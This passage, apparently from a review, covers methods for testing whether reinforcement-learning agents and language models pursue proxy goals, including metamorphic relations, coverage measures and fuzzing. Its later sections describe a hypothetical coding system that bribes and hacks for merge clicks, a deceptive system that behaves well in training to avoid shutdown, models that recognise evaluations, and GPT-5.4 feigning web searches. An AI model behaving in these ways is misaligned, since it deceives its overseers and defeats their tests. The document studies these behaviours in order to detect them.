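Suppose a tester moves the coin in a CoinRun level and adds two platforms so that the agent can reach it. The agent falls into a pit. To find out whether the new terrain is too hard, the tester keeps the platforms and puts the coin back at the right-hand end, where the agent usually gets it. If the agent falls again, the violation is evidence about its skill, not its goal. If it finishes the level, the terrain is not too hard for it.

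When the tester has moved only the coin, the source case serves as this control, but the tester still needs evidence that the agent can reach the coin's new position. If the suspected proxy is an object, such as the dish in the mouse's maze, the tester can put it where the cheese was. If the mouse goes to the dish there, it can reach that spot. Otherwise, the tester can apply the definition of capability that Shah and colleagues use and briefly train a copy of the agent with the goal in its new position. If the copy learns much faster than an untrained network, the agent already had most of the skill.

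An agent may miss a goal that it sees and can reach, even when it is not pursuing a different one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far models use their abilities, separately from how well they perform, and finds that most do not use them fully. So a tester who has ruled out the other causes still needs positive evidence that the agent is pursuing a proxy.

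Arghal and colleagues obtained such evidence by leaving a useless object in the maze. In one set of mazes, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so a tester who checked only for success would have noticed little. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

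The same model passed four tests that kept the maze equally difficult. Reflecting the maze, rotating it, transposing it, or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, which none of these changes would test.

### Comparing an agent with a goalless rule

A tester has to suspect a proxy before moving it. Langosco and colleagues use a more general criterion, which is whether some goal explains the trajectory better than a fixed rule with no goal. They took this comparison between agents and devices from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which shows how to calculate both sides of the comparison.

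In this calculation, an agent with a given goal makes one of the best moves for that goal with probability 1 − ε, and some other move with probability ε. A device is a table that lists a move for each combination of its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. One entry might be "after moving up, if there is a wall ahead, go left". Devices also make occasional errors. Since the observer does not know the error rates, the calculation averages over all possible rates.

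The corridor gives a small example. Allow the agent four moves, although up and down only lead into walls. The coin is in cell 0, and the agent takes seven steps to the right, from cell 2 to cell 9. Suppose there are just two candidate goals. If the goal is the right-hand end, all seven moves are correct, and the probability of the run is

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)⁷ dε = 1/8.

If the goal is the coin, all seven moves are errors. There are three possible errors at each step, so the probability is

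∫₀¹ (ε/3)⁷ dε = 1/17,496.

With equal priors, the agent mixture p_agt is the average of the two, or about 0.063.

For the device mixture, assume that the agent starts out facing right. It is then in the same situation at every step, with an empty cell ahead after a move to the right. A move to the right has probability 1/4 at first, and each repetition makes the next one more likely:

p_dev = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 × 7/10 = 1/120.

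This is about 0.0083. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the run came from an agent is 88%. If it did, the posterior probability that the agent's goal was the right-hand end is more than 99.9%.

The result depends on the list of candidate goals. If the observer adds eighteen more that fit the run as badly as the coin does, the prior for the right-hand end drops to 1/20 and p_agt falls to about 0.0063. The device then becomes the more probable explanation, at 57%. A straight run is easy to explain without a goal, so a route around obstacles is a better test.

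Orseau and colleagues tried the method on trajectories in a small maze with four coloured balloons. It classified running in circles and following the walls as device behaviour, and going straight to a balloon as agent behaviour. It still classified a 66-step route to a balloon only 36 steps away as agent behaviour, because the balloon was hard to reach by following simple rules.

Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the calculation could distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They used simple rules to generate four kinds of trajectory on a 20 × 20 grid, without training any agents. In the table, a smaller value of −log p means a better explanation.

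| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separated the wandering trajectory from the other three. Going to the old location counts as goal misgeneralization because the behaviour is better explained by an agent and the reward is low. But random wandering is probably the easiest kind of incompetence to recognise, and the goals were single squares that the researchers could list in full. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses the same Bayesian comparison but only roughly approximates the sum over goals, by sampling policies. The criterion also doesn't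 check whether the agent could have reached the intended goal, so the tester still needs the capability control.

### Why the proxy is hard to name

Evidence that an agent has a wrong goal often leaves several candidates for that goal. In CoinRun, the test with a permeable wall supported "move right" over "go to the wall", but only for part of the trained system. Langosco's team had trained an actor, which chooses the moves, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor carried on through. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have chosen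 "go to the wall", the wrong proxy.

Even "go to the corner" is too simple a description of the mouse's goal. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner divide. The mouse usually went to the cheese, so always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, were right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for path length. The mouse therefore seems to pursue different goals in different mazes, and a tester who moved the cheese to only one place could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

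The agent in Keys and Chests hoarded keys it had no use for. It also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys in the top right corner of the screen, where the game displays those already collected. In those episodes, the agent seems to have both misperceived the display and pursued a wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues found a similar case in a game where an agent earns reward for apples and needs shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test runs of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, lists goals that might all have worked about equally well in training, including "collect shields and apples", "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples", and "collect exactly five shields, then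 apples". The post suggests that training tends to produce the simplest goal that works. A tester could tell these three goals apart by starting a level with no monsters and plenty of shields, then counting the shields the agent takes.

### Colour, shape and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then investigated why agents had preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They built a smaller maze with no dead ends and redrew the objects in pure colours so that they would no longer vanish. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

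The researchers measured preference and capability separately. An agent's preference was the share of runs in which it reached a particular object first. Its capability was the average length of a run, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. An agent on its way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

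The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. This is probably because digital images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that relies on the red channel will respond to a yellow gem but not to a green line. On a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one.

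A goal that looks like "go to yellow things" may therefore be "go to whatever shows up in the red channel". But this explanation is incomplete. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, visible in only one channel, on a black background. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

In the largest experiment, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. Another, Agent-2875, did worse than an agent that moved at random when both objects were lines that appeared in a single channel.

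The researchers estimate that about 1 in 500 agents are outliers of this kind. A single case among 512 agents is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched for unusual agents, which made them more likely to find some. But the result shows that a diagnosis of one agent may not apply to another from the same training procedure. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 500 agents, a developer would have to train and test about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

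### Rewards in new environments and rewards inferred from behaviour

If the designers can calculate the intended reward in a new environment, they can run the agent there and score it, as most experiments on goal misgeneralization do. A low average score reveals a problem without pairs, but the average covers levels that differ in many ways. A matched pair changes only one thing, so it better indicates the cause. Matched pairs can also work when nobody can calculate the reward.

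Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. The answer is ambiguous, for two reasons that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate:

- Representational ambiguity remains whatever the experimenter does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the scale and starting point differ. A reward that is equal everywhere is compatible with any behaviour at all.
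- Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but to different behaviour elsewhere. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are an example.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions change the state can eliminate experimental ambiguity with a small number of environments. After observing the optimal policy πᵢ in environment Eᵢ, the experimenter keeps the set K(Eᵢ, πᵢ) of rewards that would make it optimal. Only rewards in every set survive:

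K = K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ …

A goal-moving relation uses the same logic. In the source case, the agent's goal could be either the coin or the right-hand end, and moving the coin to cell 0 eliminates one of them. In a related result, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if agents also value keeping their choices varied, their behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

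These proofs assume that the observer knows how the agent's behaviour follows from its reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Such errors are a serious concern when a test fails, because an agent in an unfamiliar situation may be far from optimal. If it falls into a pit by mistake, a method that assumes optimal behaviour will infer a reward for which falling was optimal.

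An agent with the right goal may also violate a relation because of what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works in ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is held constant by another drug. Two models of the disease fit everything observed so far. Under one, the new patients do well 80% of the time with the first treatment and 40% with the second. Under the other, the figures are 20% and 80%. Two systems that both aim for the best outcome for the patient could therefore choose opposite treatments if they relied on different models. A tester would have to find out what the system believed before concluding that its goal was wrong.

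### Reading the policy

Testers can read some agents' policies directly. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains a policy as a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. One test used DistShift, a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall.

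When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had predicted from the tree. After they retrained it with random positions, it learned to recognise the goal and go there. Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), also includes the case study.

The paper presents this failure as goal misgeneralization. By Langosco's criterion it looks more like a capability failure, because the agent got stuck instead of going somewhere else, and Orseau gives wall-following as an example of a device. Still, reading the tree revealed the fault before anyone had built a new level, and it suggested which relation to test. The main limitation is that this requires a readable policy. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, but its agents scored −57 in LunarLander, compared with 241 for an ordinary neural network.

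### Whether a goal is more than a summary of behaviour

All these methods treat a goal as something an agent can have, but "goal" may be just a convenient description of what the agent does. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that. Orseau and colleagues say that the probability of being an agent is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat, which we can describe equally simply as following a rule ("if it is too cold, start heating") or as having a goal ("keep the room near the chosen temperature").

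*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural measures depend on assumptions in the formal definitions of goals and agents, and probes depend on how researchers interpret a network's internal states. If so, saying that an agent ran past the coin because its goal was to go right may only restate that it ran to the right.

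One reply is that a restatement covers only the runs already observed, while a goal also predicts new ones and can turn out to be wrong. "Go to the wall" predicted what the CoinRun agent would do at the permeable wall, and the agent did something else. Brown and Young showed how much a short description can predict. They represented each agent's preferences with ten numbers, although its network had 4.8 million parameters, and modelled how training changes those numbers. After they fitted the model to agents trained on one target, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two targets in turn.

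Mini and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence by changing the goal inside the network. They raised one of the 32,768 activations at one point in the network, in a channel that tracks the cheese. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They also replaced the activity of all eleven cheese-tracking channels with activity recorded in another maze. At the point where the routes divide, the mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. A mere summary of the mouse's behaviour would not give researchers a part of the network to edit to redirect the mouse.

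This control was only partial. It worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of the edits. In the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied, similar edits changed the choice of move only when the researchers applied them to every layer at once. A tester can avoid relying on either view of goals by reporting a specific prediction, such as "this mouse will usually pass the cheese when it is far from both the corner and the mouse's path", and testing it in new mazes.

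## What a passed set of relations leaves untested

An agent can satisfy every relation in a test and still have a wrong goal. How likely this is depends on three kinds of coverage. Coverage of situations is the share of possible source and follow-up cases that the tester tried. Coverage of relations is how many kinds of change the tester made and how much of the agent's behaviour they checked. Coverage of rival goals is the share of the agent's possible proxy goals that would have failed at least one test. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a tester can run thousands of CoinRun levels under dozens of relations and still cover no rival goals.

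### Coverage of situations

For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the simplest coverage measures divide the possible states into sections and count how many the test runs visit. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, also describes measures that count pairs of states and actions, or combinations of several state variables. In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 0 and walks to a coin in cell 9 visits all ten cells, so the test covers 100% of the agent's possible positions but only 10 of the 100 pairs of agent position and coin position. Counting pairs shows that the coin never moved, but only if the tester included the coin's position in the state.

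Experiments give little support to the idea that visiting more varied states finds more faults. MDPFuzz, a tool from 2022, repeatedly alters an agent's starting state. It keeps an altered state for further use if the agent earns less reward from it or passes through states unlike those in earlier runs. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues rebuilt the tool and tried it on seven tasks. A version without the novelty check found at least as many faults in every task, and 33% more in the driving simulator CARLA. Calculating novelty also more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA.

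Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave six search methods twelve hours each on three tasks. On BipedalWalker, the method guided by state coverage found 97 distinct crashes, while random testing found 8,026. Speed explains most of the gap, because the guided method completed only 7,413 tests and random testing 444,764. The guided tests were also slightly less likely to end in a crash (1.32% against 1.81%).

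State coverage led to more varied failures. In CARLA, the same guided method found only 77 crashes, but their starting conditions fell into ten clusters on average, compared with four for the 291 crashes found by the most productive method. Variety matters more than the number of failures to a tester looking for wrong goals, since a thousand levels in which an agent runs past the coin all reveal the same fault.

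Other measures are based on activity inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Neuron coverage distinguishes between sets of tests better than code coverage does, but later studies found that it was a poor guide to faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried a more elaborate version on 200 sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images (images altered to fool the network), with a correlation of −0.54.

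*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped misclassified images into clusters that probably shared a cause, and counted each cluster as one fault. For two of the networks in the study, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults was mostly not statistically significant. Geometric diversity, which measures how much the images differ from one another, had slightly stronger correlations, of 0.25 to 0.37.

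Some newer measures can fall when tests are added, which is a more basic problem. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined one that uses the variance of each neuron's activity. If two tests produce activities of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

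*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) found that adversarial inputs increase coverage more than ordinary ones, so neuron coverage responds to some unusual inputs. But an agent pursuing the goal and one pursuing a proxy may behave the same way on an unusual input, such as a CoinRun level with new background art.

### Coverage of relations

Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2025), in *Metamorphic Coverage*, proposed a measure designed for pairs of runs. If Cov(a) is the code that a program executes on input a, the metamorphic coverage of a pair is the code that only one of the two runs executes:

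MC(a, b) = (Cov(a) ∪ Cov(b)) − (Cov(a) ∩ Cov(b)).

An example is a program meant to compute the absolute difference between two numbers. One branch handles the case where the first number is larger, and the other handles all remaining cases but wrongly adds 1 to the result. Swapping two unequal numbers sends the runs through different branches, so the outputs disagree and expose the error. Adding the same constant to both numbers keeps the runs in the same branch, so the outputs agree even when both are wrong. With enough inputs, either relation executes every line of the program, so ordinary code coverage rates them equally, but metamorphic coverage is zero for the relation that adds a constant.

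Ba and colleagues evaluated the measure on five ways of testing databases, compilers and constraint solvers. The code it picked out overlapped with the repairs for 50 of 64 bugs. Database tests generated using the measure as a guide found 41% more bugs than tests guided by code coverage. Ba and colleagues note that a relation can still find a bug when the measure is zero, because two runs can execute the same code with different numbers. Neural networks normally run this way, since they usually perform the same operations on every input.

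For an agent, a tester might instead compare visited states. It is more useful to compare different policies in the follow-up case, one pursuing the intended goal and another a proxy, than to compare one policy's two runs, which can mislead the tester about its goal. When the coin moves from cell 9 to cell 0, a policy that goes to the coin turns left instead of right, so its two runs share only the starting cell. The "right end" policy visits cells 2 to 9 both times, so the difference between its runs is zero even though moving the coin is the change that exposes it.

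### Coverage of rival goals

That comparison suggests a simple score, the share of the proxies on the tester's list whose policies violate at least one relation. In the corridor, the list contains "go to the right end" and "go to the farther end". Moving the coin to cell 0 exposes both, so the score is 100%. Suppose a colleague then points out that the coin has always been the only yellow object, and the tester adds "go to the yellow object" to the list. If the walls are never yellow, none of the five changes in the corridor exposes this proxy. The score falls to two thirds, although the tests and the agent have not changed.

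This dependence on the list is the main reason there is no agreed measure of coverage. Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage measure should have a known maximum, so testers can tell when they have done enough. Coverage of a program's lines has a known maximum because the lines can be counted, but nobody can count the goals that would have worked in training.

It still matters most that the relations cover rival goals, because a pass is evidence against a proxy goal only if an agent pursuing that proxy might have failed. Suppose a tester thinks an agent is equally likely to be going to the coin or to the right-hand end. Ten thousand passes with recoloured walls leave the odds at 1 to 1, because an agent with either goal would pass. An agent going to the right-hand end passes with probability 3/4 each time the coin is moved at random, so ten passes on independent moves change the odds to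 about 18 to 1 in favour of the coin.

Two teams working separately could roughly estimate how many proxies are missing from the list. If one team lists twelve, the other lists ten, and six appear on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's proxies. If it also found half of all plausible proxies, there are about twenty. Together the teams listed sixteen, which leaves about four unlisted. The number unlisted is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same things.

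### What the numbers rule out

Even a tester who lists every feature that stayed fixed in training can leave many combinations of them untested. Suppose ten features of a robot's kitchen never varied in training, and the tester has one alternative value for each. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible scenes, including the one used in training. Changing one feature at a time tests ten new scenes, and changing two at a time tests another 45, which leaves 968 untested.

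If the danger comes mainly from pairs of features, five new scenes can be enough to test ten features. The tester changes each feature in three of the five scenes, using a different trio of scenes for each feature. Five scenes contain ten possible trios, and any two trios share at least one scene. For every pair of features, there is therefore a scene where both change, one where only the first changes, and one where only the second changes. However, each scene contains six changes at once, so a failure does not show which of them mattered. A proxy that depends on three or more features could also pass.

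A tester can also miss a fault by treating a feature as if it had only two values. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of unknown variables and then worked out a sum. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?". A tester who compared only two and three unknowns would have concluded that the number did not matter.

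Passing many pairs puts an upper bound on the estimated violation rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 pairs, that probability is 5% when p is about 1%, so a tester who sees no violations can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The 95% limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 pairs without a violation.

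The pairs must be independent. Thirty repetitions on each of ten levels also make 300 pairs, but if the result depends almost entirely on the level, there are effectively only ten observations, and the limit is about 26%.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of situation the tester sampled. If 5% of the situations an agent meets in use are of a kind the tests never included, the agent could fail in all of them. Its overall failure rate could then be nearly 6%, even though the tests established a limit of 1%.

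By the same formula, ruling out a one-in-500 outlier like the one in the study of colour and shape would take about 1,500 agents. Training them on one processor would take about six weeks in that study's small maze and almost seven years in the original game. A developer who plans to use only one agent can test that agent directly, but should repeat the tests after retraining it.

### Proxies that no tried relation exposes

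More runs do not help if the proxy and the goal require the same behaviour under every transformation the tester uses, as "go to the farther end" did when the tester mirrored the corridor. Suppose a game displays the score, and an agent has learned to make the score rise instead of to get the coin. As long as only the coin raises the score, the two goals require the same behaviour wherever the tester puts the coin, the walls or the starting point. To separate them, the tester has to change the game's code so that something else raises the score. The difference would not matter in practice if no situation could separate the two goals, but the agent may later meet one that the tester never created.

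Some untested relations involve features so familiar that nobody thinks to vary them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. The assistant may have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where she prefers, and the difference appears only when she wants video calls. Their other examples of features that stay fixed in training include the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries.

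An agent can also create the new situation itself by becoming more skilled. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was still bad at chopping, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both required it to improve. Once it was good enough, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. A tester could have revealed the problem earlier by starting the agent with only a few trees, but would have had to foresee the shortage.

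Other situations are very hard to simulate. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary programming system that learns to get people to click "merge", the button that accepts its code, instead of learning to write useful code. Writing useful code remains the best way to get clicks until the system can hack other computers and bribe people without anyone noticing. Testers cannot safely give it a real opportunity to do this, and a capable system might recognise an artificial one. They also describe a deceptive system that pursues an unwanted goal but acts in training exactly like a system with the intended goal, because it knows that its developers may shut it down for bad behaviour.

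### Agents that recognise a test

One metamorphic relation is that an agent's behaviour should not depend on whether it believes it is being tested. The source case contains signs of a test, and the follow-up case presents the same task without them. The relation matters mainly for language models, some of which can tell tests from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of traditional test as tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. These figures measure how well the model recognises tests, and a model that recognises a test may still behave normally.

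Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the relation itself. They presented the same 20 tasks to language models as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a standalone request. They worded each task in two ways, because any change of wording can change a model's answers. OLMo-3-Instruct gave harmful help in 3.6% of responses when the prompt mentioned an evaluation and 7.1% when it mentioned a live user. Three other models tended to refuse less often in the evaluation version than in the live version. But most of the differences between models disappeared when a second program judged the responses, so this small study mainly shows how to run the test.

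Other results on how awareness of being tested affects models are also mixed. According to a summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a 2025 study changed models' internal awareness of being tested and found that their safety-related behaviour shifted in directions that varied between models. A 2026 study added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

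A tester who finds no difference also has to check that the follow-up case changed what the model believed. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers told models that they were talking to real users, but the models still thought they were being evaluated 15% to 55% of the time. If a model thinks both cases are tests, it will satisfy the relation even if it behaves differently when it believes the users are real.

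The tester also can't rely on a model's responses to reveal that it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six open models. In every model, probes on at least one layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to one set of test prompts contained no sign that it recognised a test. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's responses so often stated that it was being tested.

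One way to make tests harder for models to recognise is to make them more realistic. Williams and colleagues took the opening parts of real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. However, the forecasts of bad behaviour were sometimes far too low. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, and did so 21 times as often in real use as the simulation had predicted. Rare failures are also easy to miss, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

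Tests of dangerous tasks are harder to make realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so a model given such work could reasonably suspect a test. If it later met the same kinds of task in real use, it might suspect a test there too, in which case the original results would still be informative.

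### Finding the missing cases

Testers can search for difficult cases instead of sampling at random, as researchers did to find severe contradictions in a chess engine. Kang and colleagues found that different search methods rarely discovered crashes from the same starting conditions, so combining methods covers more cases. A search can find wrong goals only if it can move the goal and everything that might serve as a proxy for it, and if a missed goal counts as a failure.

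Searching for disagreement between agents could reveal a proxy that nobody has named. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many functions that all perform well in training and asking a person whenever the functions disagree. In the same way, a tester could train several agents with different random seeds and look for levels where some collect the coin and others do not. This would not reveal a proxy that every agent has learned.

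With a reusable test suite, a single search can produce tests for many agents. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 agents for each of four simple video games. They ran up to 20 of these agents on each candidate test and kept tests that at least one agent passed and many failed. They also sorted the tests by the behaviour they produced, to avoid filling the suite with near-copies. On 20 other agents, tests chosen this way caused more failures than tests chosen for defeating one particular agent. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the average failure rate was 60.7%, compared with 49.8% for the tests chosen against a single agent.

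Requiring at least one agent to pass removes impossible tests, but it could also remove the best tests of goals. If all the agents had trained with the coin at the right-hand end, they might all run past a coin placed elsewhere, and the method would discard that level as possibly unsolvable. Kang and colleagues' check has the same weakness, because they counted a failure only if a second trained agent succeeded in the same situation. The group of agents should include a policy written or trained to pursue the intended goal everywhere, along with policies that pursue known proxies. A suite could then keep the pairs of levels that the intended-goal policy passes and at least one proxy policy fails.

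Shah and colleagues also proposed estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when varied. Suppose developers list 400 such features, vary 50 of them chosen at random, and find that six reveal a wrong goal. The estimate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 24%. Between 18 and 97 features on the full list would probably cause the failure, so testing a few hand-picked features would not be enough. The estimate would not cover features missing from the list, or features that cause the failure only in combination.

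Later experiments have measured parts of this. Brown and Young varied the colour and shape of objects for 108 agents. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* made 42 kinds of change to robots' tasks, but measured whether the robots succeeded, not which goal they pursued. *Propensity Inference* (2026) uses a similar design for language models. It varies features of a scenario, such as whether the model faces replacement and how much oversight its actions receive, and estimates each feature's effect on how often the model mentions being tested. To get Shah's estimate from this design, a researcher would have to choose the features from a record of what never varied in training, and check after each change which goal the agent pursued.
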